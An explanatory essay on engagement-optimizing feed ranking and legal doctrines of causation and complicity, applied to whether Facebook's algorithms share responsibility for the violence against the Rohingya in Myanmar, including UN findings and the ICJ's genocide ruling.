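# Assigning Responsibility When Engagement-Optimizing Algorithms Contribute to Mass Violence

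## How engagement ranking works and how the law assigns blame

Most social media companies use software to decide the order in which people see posts. An engagement-optimizing system chooses and orders posts to maximize the reactions it predicts from each user, or the time it predicts each user will spend. Posts that the system promotes reach more people than they would in a neutral order, and this extra exposure is called amplification. Investigators, journalists and survivors have blamed such systems for helping to spread hatred before massacres, ethnic killings and terrorist attacks, and some of the bereaved have sued.

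Responsibility is hard to assign because several groups contribute in different ways. Executives set an objective, and engineers build software to achieve it. Users write the posts, including those that call for killing, and other people carry out the killings. Whether the company shares responsibility depends on four separate questions. Did its system add to the violence? Was the link close enough to count legally? Was the company culpable, meaning it intended, knew or should have foreseen enough to deserve blame? Does an immunity, such as the US statute known as Section 230, prevent a court from considering these questions?

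### From a post to a place in the feed

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by three Facebook managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), explains feed ranking through an imaginary user called Juan. Since his last visit, Juan's friends, groups and favourite pages have posted more than a thousand items that could appear in his feed. After some checks for rule-breaking content, a lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely Juan is to like, comment on or share each remaining post. The system combines the predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and makes a last pass for variety so that Juan does not get one video after another. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now says the feed uses more than 100 prediction models. Some of them identify problematic posts so that the system can show those posts to fewer people.

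What Juan does next becomes training data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the system essentially predicts a user's reaction from how similar people reacted to similar posts. Past reactions are a poor guide to what people want, because an angry reply and an admiring one both count as replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, in which the ranking system tended to amplify posts at odds with the users' stated values. Replies seem to be the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but users often replied to posts they disliked, and the system appeared to learn more from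 replies than from more common reactions. The study was observational, so the greater influence of replies is an inference.

The company's own judgment enters when the system merges the predictions. In simplified form:

score = affinity × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, each w is the weight the company gives that reaction, and affinity measures how close the user is to the person who posted. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's ranking system from its published code, and they rightly distinguish the probabilities from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts and can be mistaken, while the weights are choices somebody at the platform made about what each reaction is worth.

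Facebook's ranking weights became public in 2021 through documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US authorities. They were part of the "meaningful social interactions" change, which Mosseri announced in January 2018, in *Bringing People Closer Together*, as a way to favour conversation among friends and family. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the scale from an internal note. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people shared only a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report the same points for everything except invitations,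 where they put a reply at 5 and a "significant" RSVP at 30. Narayanan's reconstruction, which he calls his best understanding, is that the ranking system multiplied these weights by predicted probabilities.

Suppose one of a user's friends posts a soup recipe and another posts a false rumour that members of a local minority have kidnapped a child. The calculation below uses the reported weights and invented probabilities.

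| Reaction | Weight | Recipe: probability | Recipe: points | Rumour: probability | Rumour: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Sum | | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 2.24 |

The recipe should draw slightly more reactions in total, but the rumour scores three times as high and goes to the top. Most of its lead comes from comments, some of which may be from people objecting to it. With equal weights, the recipe would rank higher, 0.26 to 0.23. It would also rank slightly higher if the rumour came from a stranger, because the 0.3 multiplier would cut the rumour's score to 0.67 (assuming the multiplier for a friend is 1). No term in the sum depends on whether the rumour is true or whom it is about.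 Separate rules for demoting harmful posts might or might not catch the rumour.

Research partly supports the table's invented probabilities. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, an analysis of 2.7 million observations from Facebook and Twitter, found that posts about political opponents were consistently more likely to be shared than posts about the author's own side. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), an experiment with human participants, found that news consumed by people with extreme views became more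 popular when the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalization. However, Li and Gao found that among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. Falsehood on X therefore seems to have gained from quick one-click reactions, whereas in the table it gains from comments. These studies provide evidence about exposure, but none measured violence.

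The 2018 weights cannot have contributed to the 2017 killings of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, so an argument about Myanmar has to rest on the earlier system. Facebook already ranked by engagement at that time. Mosseri's announcement lists reactions, comments and shares among the signals then in use, and The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* dates the fivefold weight on emoji reactions to 2017.

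Ranking also changes what people write, because they can see which posts do well. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that its most divisive material was going viral while its posts about self-care and animals struggled to spread. One post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Hagey and Horwitz report that a Polish political party told Facebook's researchers it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new ranking. These accounts come from interested parties, and a publisher that has lost traffic has reason to blame the algorithm. But Facebook received similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India, and its own data scientists took them seriously. Facebook's spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before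 platforms existed. That may well be true, but the ranking could still have made them worse.

If the incentive works as the parties described, the system contributes both by spreading the rumour and by having led somebody to expect a reward for rumours of this kind.

### The legal tests

Lawyers in the English-speaking world divide causation into two parts. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements set out the principles of US law, now calls them factual causation and scope of liability. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, approve of this change because the Institute had spent 75 years conflating an empirical question, whether something contributed to the harm, with a normative one, whether a person should be held responsible for it.

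Courts mostly use the but-for test to decide factual causation. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened, so a judge considers whether the victim would still have been harmed without the defendant's conduct. The test fails when more than one cause was sufficient to produce the harm. If two people separately light fires, each big enough to burn down a house, the house would have burned down even if only one of them had lit a fire. Neither fire is therefore a but-for cause, but courts impose liability anyway.

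The substantial factor test is one way to justify doing so, because it counts a factor as a cause if it contributed more than trivially. The test gives the sensible answer about the fires, but it gives judges no threshold for what is more than trivial.

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set," is more exact. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the American tort scholar Richard Wright refined and named it in the 1980s. Under the test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not be enough without it. Each arsonist's fire is therefore a cause, because that fire, dry timber and air are enough to burn the house, but timber and air alone are not. Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple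 Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do so once they learn of it, though he is not a neutral source because he helped develop it. The test is useful here because it covers contributory causation, where several causes together produce a harm that none could produce alone, even if removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

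Proximate cause limits legal liability. Every killing has countless factual causes, including the killer's parents, but the law holds people liable only when the harm is closely enough connected to their conduct, usually because they could have foreseen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the usual formulas (not remote, not freakish, not a coincidence) and calls them bromides that judges treat as synonyms, although decided cases show that they differ.

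A superseding cause is a later act, often a deliberate crime, so independent or extraordinary that it ends the earlier actor's liability. According to the encyclopedia, a later human act ends liability only if the person acted freely, was a responsible agent, was seriously culpable, and did not act on a motive the defendant had supplied. A long chain of intermediaries does not by itself end liability. *Proximate Cause Explained* discusses *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a New York case in which a shop owner remained liable for a child's injury although four other people had intervened over several months.

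Complicity makes a person responsible for someone else's wrong because they helped or encouraged it with a culpable state of mind. Its main form is aiding and abetting, whose elements vary between legal systems. A lookout at a burglary is an accomplice even if he never has to give a warning and may have made no difference to the crime. He cannot defend himself by saying that the burglar chose freely, because complicity is meant for cases where someone else chose to commit the wrong.

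### One attack, three causes

In a hypothetical village, a group of men will attack the minority quarter only if at least 60 of them gather, because they expect the residents to drive off a smaller group. Ninety come, and they kill twelve people. Thirty of the attackers had heard a preacher call for the quarter to be burned, and a militia going door to door had recruited another thirty. The last thirty came because a ranked feed put a rumour about a kidnapping at the top of their screens, whereas a chronological feed would have placed it far down.

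Suppose a feed, a sermon and a militia each bring 30 men to an attack, and any two of these groups are enough to carry it out but one is not. Without the feed, 60 men still gather, so the feed is not a but-for cause. The same is true of the sermon and the militia, so the but-for test implies that none of the three caused the attack, which is implausible. The NESS test avoids this result because it counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The feed's 30 men and the sermon's 30 are enough together, but the sermon's 30 alone are not, so the feed is a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts also impose liability where any two of three factors would have been enough.

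Small changes in the numbers alter the answers about the feed.

| Version | Feed's recruits | Other recruits | But-for cause? | Substantial factor? | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny share | 3 | 87 | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Narrow margin | 15 | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the tiny-share version, the feed passes the NESS test because its three men and 57 of the others make 60, and that group would be too small for the attack without the three. Some readers will distrust NESS because it counts almost anything that pushed in the right direction as a cause. Its defenders can reply that a small contribution is a reason to limit liability or damages, not to deny that the three men helped. In the narrow-margin version, the feed passes every test, but only because fifteen fewer men would have left the crowd at 50, too few for the attack.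 In a real attack nobody knows the threshold, so nobody knows which row of the table applies.

Proximate cause depends on facts that the head count leaves out. The preacher wanted the quarter to burn, so his foresight is easy to establish. For the company, a judge would want to know whether anyone had warned it that such rumours had preceded attacks in neighbouring villages, and how it responded.

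The attackers' own decision to kill might count as a superseding cause. It cannot relieve the preacher of responsibility, since he or she gave them their motive, but whether it relieves the company is less clear. The company's lawyers would argue that the motive came from the person who started the rumour and that the company supplied only an audience. The victims' lawyers would answer that a rumour becomes a motive when it is repeated to receptive people, and that the system is designed to find such people. Both arguments have some merit, and the general definition of a superseding cause does not settle which is right.

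The preacher and the company differ most under the law of complicity. In the equal-shares version, they contributed the same number of men, but the preacher is an accomplice because he meant to encourage the attack. The company is probably not one unless somebody there knew the rumour's effect and kept promoting it. Even then, it may not be an accomplice where the law requires purpose.

### Why optimization strains these doctrines

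Nobody at the company picks the rumour that gets amplified, whereas a newspaper editor who prints a call to kill has chosen to print it. Narayanan describes engineers who aim to be neutral towards all content that does not break the rules or come close to breaking them, and who use data to determine what to amplify. Any culpable state of mind would therefore have to concern a more general decision, such as choosing the algorithm's objective or keeping it after warnings.

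Such decisions leave records. In April 2020 a Facebook manager, Anna Stepanov, briefed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg on a proposal to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already made such changes for civic and health posts and in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In a memo reported by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the engagement measure). The memo is good evidence that the company weighed harm against engagement, but the law often requires something closer to proof that someone had a particular attack in mind, which the memo does not provide.

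It is also unclear how much a company can control what its algorithm promotes. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X knew angry replies were spreading provocative posts, and that boosting predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold cut the problem by an order of magnitude. Facebook was less successful. In 2020 it lowered the weight on reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high, which Narayanan suspects may have rewarded divisive posts again. When Li and Gao simulated changes to X's weights, the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources hardly shrank and sometimes grew. They narrowed it by withholding promotion until the system predicted some replies or quotations as well as one-click reactions. A claimant who argues that the company should have used a safer design needs to specify that design, and changing the weights, the obvious choice, may not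 work.

Liability depends heavily on whether the company's conduct is described as an act or an omission. Leaving a rumour online is an omission, and the law rarely punishes a failure to prevent harm unless the defendant had a special duty or created the danger. Courts are also much less willing to impose liability for omissions where the harm would have happened anyway. Ranking the rumour first, however, looks like an act. The same facts can therefore support a weak claim or a stronger one, which gives claimants good reason to emphasise design and amplification over failures to delete.

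That choice requires the claimant to isolate what the ranking added. Wright and Puppe state the general rule that the wrongful aspect of the conduct must have caused the injury. If 30 men came because of the rumour but 20 of them would have seen it in a chronological feed, the ranking accounts for the other ten. But Narayanan points out that a chronological feed also favours people who already have large followings, so there is no neutral order to measure against.

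Showing a post to one person adds very little to the risk of violence. By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with a recommended post less than 1% of the time, and the chance that a post moves someone to violence must be far smaller. But if seeing the rumour raises a person's chance of joining an attack by one in 100,000, we should expect ten more attackers when a million people see it, though nobody could identify those ten. Lawyers distinguish between general causation, whether a factor can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, whether it caused this particular harm. Statistics may establish general causation but leave a bereaved family with no proof of specific causation. Some courts have responded to similar gaps by presuming causation, or by making defendants pay in proportion to the statistical probability that they caused the harm, but Wright and Puppe regard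 these as second-best rules for cases where proof is generally impossible.

The company's own experiments will not show whether its ranking algorithm contributed to mass violence. Platforms test a change by giving it to a random sample of users and comparing them with everyone else, which works only if what happens to one group does not affect the other. A massacre affects both groups, and its victims may not use the platform at all.

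The company can be liable even though many other people contributed to the violence. The author of the rumour, those who passed it on, the preacher, the militia and the killers all had a part, but when several wrongdoers are each needed for a harm, tort law commonly makes every one of them liable for the whole of it. The others' worse conduct is a defence only if a court finds that their acts supersede the company's, so that the company is not a proximate cause of the harm.

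### How much proof, and at what stage

The same evidence can meet one body's standard of proof and fall short of another's. A United Nations inquiry typically reports what it has "reasonable grounds" to believe, meaning that reliable information would lead a prudent person to that conclusion. It does not convict anyone or award damages. A civil court ordinarily requires the claimant to show that a fact is more likely than not, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose witnesses in the village say the rumour was on everybody's phone the night before, and the company's records confirm that its system promoted it. An inquiry might reasonably report that the platform contributed. A civil court would still have to decide whether the feed brought enough men to count as a cause under the court's chosen test. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt both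 causation and what some person at the company knew or intended.

Wright and Puppe argue that a court applying the more-likely-than-not standard should come to believe, at least minimally, that the defendant's conduct caused the particular injury. They object to reading the standard as a probability just over 50%, because a statistical probability alone does not supply that belief. If they are right, even a very good study of feeds and violence may not be enough for a civil claimant to prove causation.

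Many American cases are dismissed before the court considers evidence. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts properly alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. The ruling therefore does not establish whether the feed contributed to a killing, whichever side wins.

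## Myanmar: what investigators found about Facebook's part in the violence

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation in northern Rakhine State that killed thousands of Rohingya and drove most of the survivors out of the country. By then most internet users in Myanmar used Facebook, where hatred of the Rohingya was common. A United Nations fact-finding mission, a consultancy hired by Facebook, a UN evidence-gathering body and Amnesty International have since examined the company's part in the violence.

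Discussions of the investigators' work often merge the claims that Facebook hosted hatred of the Rohingya, that it moderated that hatred badly, that its ranking system amplified the hatred, and that the amplification led to more killing. The evidence for hosting and bad moderation is very strong. Amplification is likely, but nobody outside the company has measured it, and there is little evidence that it increased the killing.

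### Rakhine before and after Facebook

Persecution of the Rohingya began long before social media. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes decades of state policy against them. The state recognises 135 "national races" but not the Rohingya, so most of them have ended up stateless. Officials restricted their travel, marriages and number of children. Large numbers fled in the 1970s and again in the 1990s.

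Facebook arrived in Myanmar in 2011, when the military was loosening its control and only about 1% of the population was online. Foreign telecoms companies entered the market in 2014, and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. Phone shops often sold handsets with Facebook already installed. By 2018, Facebook had 18 to 20 million users in a country of just over 50 million.

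Two waves of violence hit Rakhine in June and October 2012, before most of these users joined. A government inquiry counted 192 dead and 8,614 destroyed houses, and the UN mission thought the true numbers were probably much higher. The mission concluded that a nationalist party, monks' organisations and some officials had run a campaign of dehumanisation for months beforehand, through publications, public statements, rallies and a boycott of Muslim shops, whereas the government described a clash between two communities. Facebook played some part even then, since a spokesman for the president used his account to warn that armed Rohingya "terrorists" were crossing the border, but very few people could have seen his post in a feed. Organisers therefore prepared mass violence against the same minority, in the same place, with little help from a ranking system.

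An army operation between October 2016 and February 2017 drove about 87,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts, and the army responded with what it called clearance operations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, later accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to its judgment. More than 700,000 people fled, and about 392 villages were partly or completely destroyed.

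### The army's pages

The most detailed evidence about what was on Facebook comes from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN set up to collect evidence for use in court. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017, classifying what they published and tracing who ran them.

Investigators found more than 10,000 items of hate speech on Facebook pages that had creators, administrators and editors in common. Some of these people posted from IP addresses that the military used. The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. Some pages looked like celebrity fan pages and had no visible connection to the army, so their followers had no reason to suspect who was writing the posts.

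The ICJ relied on evidence from the same network. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the hate speech appeared on 36 of the 43 pages and that the commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. The posts called the Rohingya animals and a threat to the survival of Buddhism.

These figures show that the army ran a large, coordinated and partly secret campaign on Facebook. They do not show what share of all anti-Rohingya material came from the army, because the analysts chose pages linked to the army. They also do not show how many people saw each post. Some of the posts came too late to have contributed to the worst of the killing, which took place in the first weeks of the operation.

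The army hid that it ran the pages, which helps Facebook's defence a little, since a company that the army deceived looks less culpable than one that knowingly gave it an audience. But the posts were public, and a moderator who could read Burmese could see that a page was calling people animals, even without knowing who ran it.

### A shortage of people who could read the posts

Reuters journalists found in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing reported posts in early 2015. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes warnings that researchers and activists gave the company in the years before the killings. In 2015, for example, the technology entrepreneur David Madden told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide.

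The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), which contains the evidence behind the mission's main report, describes a post that targeted a human rights defender for supposedly cooperating with the mission. Mission staff reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the rules. Facebook removed the post some weeks later, after a contact inside the company intervened, but copies continued to circulate.

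The mission found that Facebook had been "slow and ineffective", as Jamieson and Whittaker reported in *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'* (2018). On the day the mission published its report, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018), and banned several senior military officials, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

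Facebook made a second admission in November 2018, when it published an assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar. It accepted that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to foment division and incite violence offline. Facebook had hired the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to carry out the assessment. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, interviewed about 60 people there and also spoke to Facebook employees. BSR was working for Facebook, which is more a reason to discount its praise than its criticism. A more serious limitation is that BSR mostly looked ahead, to matters such as the 2020 election, and did not reconstruct what users had seen in 2017.

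The claim that Facebook moderated badly rests on staffing figures, the company's admissions and the investigators' own tests. Few claims about a platform's conduct have better support. The claim's legal weakness is that failing to remove posts is only an omission, unless Facebook itself added to the danger.

### Evidence about the ranking system

Amnesty argues that Facebook added to the danger because its algorithms actively promoted anti-Rohingya hatred, rather than leaving it to spread without help. Amnesty's researchers interviewed Rohingya refugees and people who had studied or worked on the platform, and read the internal documents that Haugen disclosed.

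Those documents are damaging to Facebook, but the findings are not specific to Myanmar. In 2016, Facebook researchers looking at political groups in Germany wrote that the company's recommendation systems were making extremism worse. In 2019, company researchers wrote that features such as virality and optimisation for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook's products around the world.

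The most direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar concerns a video of Ashin Wirathu, a nationalist monk notorious for his sermons against Muslims. According to an internal document that Amnesty cites, more than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests or plays another video after the one a user has chosen. Most viewers had therefore not gone looking for it. However, the evidence covers only one video and Facebook's video recommender, and the document dates from after the 2017 killings.

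The argument for 2017 itself is an inference. Facebook already ranked posts by predicted reactions, posts attacking an out-group tend to attract reactions, and the army's pages published thousands of such posts to a large audience. The ranking system therefore very likely promoted some of them.

It is unclear how much engagement ranking promoted the army's posts. The commander-in-chief's office had 2.9 million followers, who would have received its posts in a chronological feed as well. A chronological feed also favors pages that post often, as the army's pages did, so some of them might have reached more people without engagement ranking. Army staff also amplified material themselves by publishing the same text on several pages within minutes. Investigators would need Facebook's data to separate these effects. The UN mission asked for figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar and expressed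 regret that the company could not provide them by country.

### Whether the posts led to more killing

The most quoted statement about Facebook and the Rohingya was made to journalists rather than in a report. In March 2018, while the UN mission was still at work, its chair, the Indonesian lawyer Marzuki Darusman, told them that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* quotes his narrower claim that followed, that it had "substantively contributed to the level of acrimony and dissension and conflict" among the public. He was describing how people in Myanmar felt about one another and did not mention the army's killings.

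The written findings, published that August and September, were more cautious. The mission called the role of social media significant. It had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had made people more receptive to calls for violence. But it left open how far posts had led to actual violence and asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question. The written findings deserve more weight than the remark because all three members of the mission agreed to them and they had to meet the mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds". Later summaries have tended to leave out this caution. *How 'unchecked' impacts led Facebook to contribute to Myanmar violence* (2024), from FIHRRST, a foundation that Darusman chairs, attributes to the mission the view that Facebook fuelled sentiments "that led to violence".

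The mission's methods explain why its findings on Facebook went no further. Its staff conducted 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses, obtained satellite images and authenticated documents and videos, but Myanmar's government never let them into the country. Survivors could describe who attacked a village and what the attackers shouted, but could not know what the attackers had read on their phones beforehand.

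Another strong explanation is that the army planned the operation and needed no algorithm to carry it out. The mission found that the army had moved extra troops into northern Rakhine in the weeks before 25 August. The operations began within hours of the insurgents' attacks, across a wide area and in a similar pattern from village to village. At the time, Min Aung Hlaing spoke of finishing a job that earlier governments had left undone. Soldiers follow orders, and the army had driven out Rohingya long before Facebook existed. On this view, the posts publicized a decision the generals had already made.

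This explanation is hard to improve on for the killings by soldiers, but it is less complete for the violence by civilians. Non-Rohingya residents joined some of the attacks, and the ICJ found that Myanmar had done nothing to restrain them. They were outside the army's chain of command, so what they had heard about their neighbours probably mattered more. *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) describes a video from August 2017, posted on Facebook, in which a soldier says that his unit has come to clear the villages of "those animals" and adds, "If you can carry a sword, carry a sword." If the ranking system showed such material to people who then took part, Facebook might be a but-for cause of the deaths they caused, even though the attack as a whole would have gone ahead without them.

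The feed might also have affected the generals. The UN mission observed that the army had used the crisis to present itself as the nation's protector and had become more popular with the Buddhist majority. Commanders who expected public approval had less reason to hold back, and Facebook may have increased that approval. The army ran dozens of pages, some of them in secret, which suggests that its officers cared about public opinion. But testing whether Facebook influenced the generals would require evidence of what they discussed and expected, and nobody has produced any.

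The link between Facebook posts and violence is clearer in smaller incidents. In July 2014 a false accusation that Muslim teashop owners in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook, where Wirathu shared it. Two men died in the riots that followed. Officials imposed a curfew and blocked Facebook, and the violence subsided, although nobody knows which measure worked. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a similar sequence in Johor, Malaysia, where attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in October 2026 after two Facebook clips went viral. The clips appeared to show Rohingya youths challenging Malays to a fight, and police believe they triggered the attack. In both cases a particular rumour came shortly before a particular attack, which is much better evidence of causation than a general climate of hatred. But neither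 case is strong evidence about the effect of ranking. The Malaysian clips were part of a campaign that used bots and fake accounts, which may account for much of the spread.

To find out whether amplification increased the killing in 2017, investigators would need at least two kinds of data. The first is Facebook's records of which posts each account saw, how high they appeared, and whether they came from a followed page, a friend's reshare or a recommendation. Researchers could use these to rerun the feeds in chronological order and estimate how much exposure amplification added. The second is a record of where civilians joined the attacks. Mobile coverage reached different parts of Rakhine at different times, so researchers could compare villages with similar histories and a similar army presence but different exposure to the posts. If civilians joined more often where exposure was higher,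 the case that amplification increased the killing would be much stronger. To find out whether it influenced the soldiers, investigators would also need the army's own orders and messages.

### Contribution without a court

Amnesty applied the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, so it did not need to establish causation to the standard of a civil trial. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011. They are not legally binding, but many companies, including Meta, have committed to them. The mission recommended them as a baseline for every platform active in Myanmar (reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*). The principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm.

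| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own activity produces the harm | Stop the activity and provide a remedy |
| Contribute to | Its activity enables or encourages someone else to do the harm | Stop its part, press the others to stop, and help to provide a remedy |
| Directly linked | The harm connects to its products or services through a business relationship, but it did not contribute | Use whatever influence it has; it may help with a remedy but need not |

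Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adds that a contribution must be substantial. It also lists factors to consider, such as whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it did anything to reduce the risk. The middle category therefore resembles the substantial factor test, but it also takes some account of foreseeability, as the law does.

Amnesty concluded that Meta had contributed substantially to the harm, citing the amplification, the warnings Meta had ignored, and its failure to examine the risks of operating in a country with a history of violence against the Rohingya. A defender of Meta could reply that the company merely provided a service that the army misused, which would make it at most "directly linked" to the harm. The distinction matters because only a company that contributed is expected to help with a remedy.

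This reply is weaker if Amnesty's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on amplification, and it may not. In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a company can come to contribute to a harm if it knows it is linked to that harm and fails for a long time to take reasonable steps. Facebook's record on moderation fits that description quite well, so Amnesty's classification could be right even if engagement ranking added little. But showing that Facebook "contributed" in this sense would not satisfy a court that requires proof of specific causation.

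Rohingya refugees have sought the remedy that the Guiding Principles call for. Youth groups in the camps at Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project. In February 2021 the company declined, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropic activities. That answer missed the point, since the groups were asking for reparation rather than charity. Refugees then complained to the US government office that handles grievances under the OECD's guidelines for companies, and others sued Meta in California.

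When Amnesty published its findings in 2022, Meta said that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army accountable and that advice from local organisations, the UN mission and the BSR assessment guided its safety work in the country. Neither statement addresses whether Meta owes the refugees anything. In December 2026, Solomon still regarded the company's accountability as unresolved.

### The Gambia's search for records

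The Gambia, a mostly Muslim country in West Africa, had the best chance of forcing Facebook to disclose what it knew. In November 2019 it sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice for breaching the Genocide Convention. In June 2020 it asked a federal court in Washington to order Facebook to hand over posts and messages from Myanmar officials and soldiers whose accounts the company had removed, along with records of the company's internal investigations. US law allows parties to foreign proceedings to seek evidence this way.

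Facebook objected that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, prohibits service providers from disclosing what their users write. In September 2021 a magistrate judge rejected that argument for the removed material and ordered disclosure. Robertson's *Judge orders Facebook to hand over Myanmar officials' hate posts* quotes the remark that Facebook "taking up the mantle of privacy rights is rich with irony". A district judge of the same court largely overturned the order that December.

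Some of the evidence also reached the ICJ through the IIMM. The head of the IIMM complained publicly in August 2020 that Facebook was withholding material, and the company then began to share data with his investigators. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, the IIMM gave the parties nine analytical reports, including its study of the Facebook pages.

The Gambia had to prove what Myanmar's army did and intended, so it asked Facebook for the army's communications and for the company's investigations of the army's accounts. It did not need records of how Facebook ranked posts, so even if the court in Washington had granted the full request, the documents would have revealed little about algorithmic amplification.

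### What the International Court of Justice decided

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) notes that the court had never before found that a state had committed genocide. Online hatred mattered to two parts of the case, and Myanmar lost one and won the other.

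The first concerned intent. Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, at least in part, and the court infers this from circumstantial evidence only if no other inference is reasonable. The Gambia had used the IIMM's analysis to argue that the army deliberately produced and promoted hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The judges counted the campaign as evidence of intent, along with acts such as the burning of villages and sexual violence. They also found that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had together "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence".

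Six judges dissented. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the same facts. EJIL: Talk! argues that the majority kept to the court's strict standard of proof in principle but applied it more flexibly than in the past.

The Gambia also claimed that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide, which the convention treats as a separate wrong. The court rejected this claim by 14 votes to one. Solomon reports that the judges accepted that the posts had encouraged violence and hatred, but were not satisfied that the people who wrote them specifically intended to destroy the Rohingya or that the posts directly called for genocide. The two rulings are compatible because a post that calls people animals can help show an army's purpose when the same army is burning their villages,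 even if the post does not directly call on the public to destroy them.

The court has jurisdiction only over states and made no finding about Meta's conduct, but its judgment affects the arguments about the company. Claimants can now cite the world's highest court when they argue that the army's propaganda, much of it on Facebook, helped create the conditions for the violence. This gives some support for a causal link, though it concerns the army's campaign as a whole, and the court did not determine what the ranking system added to it. Meta's lawyers can point out that the judges declined to classify even the army's own posts as incitement to genocide. They can also argue that a finding that the state had genocidal intent makes it more likely that the killings would have happened without Facebook.

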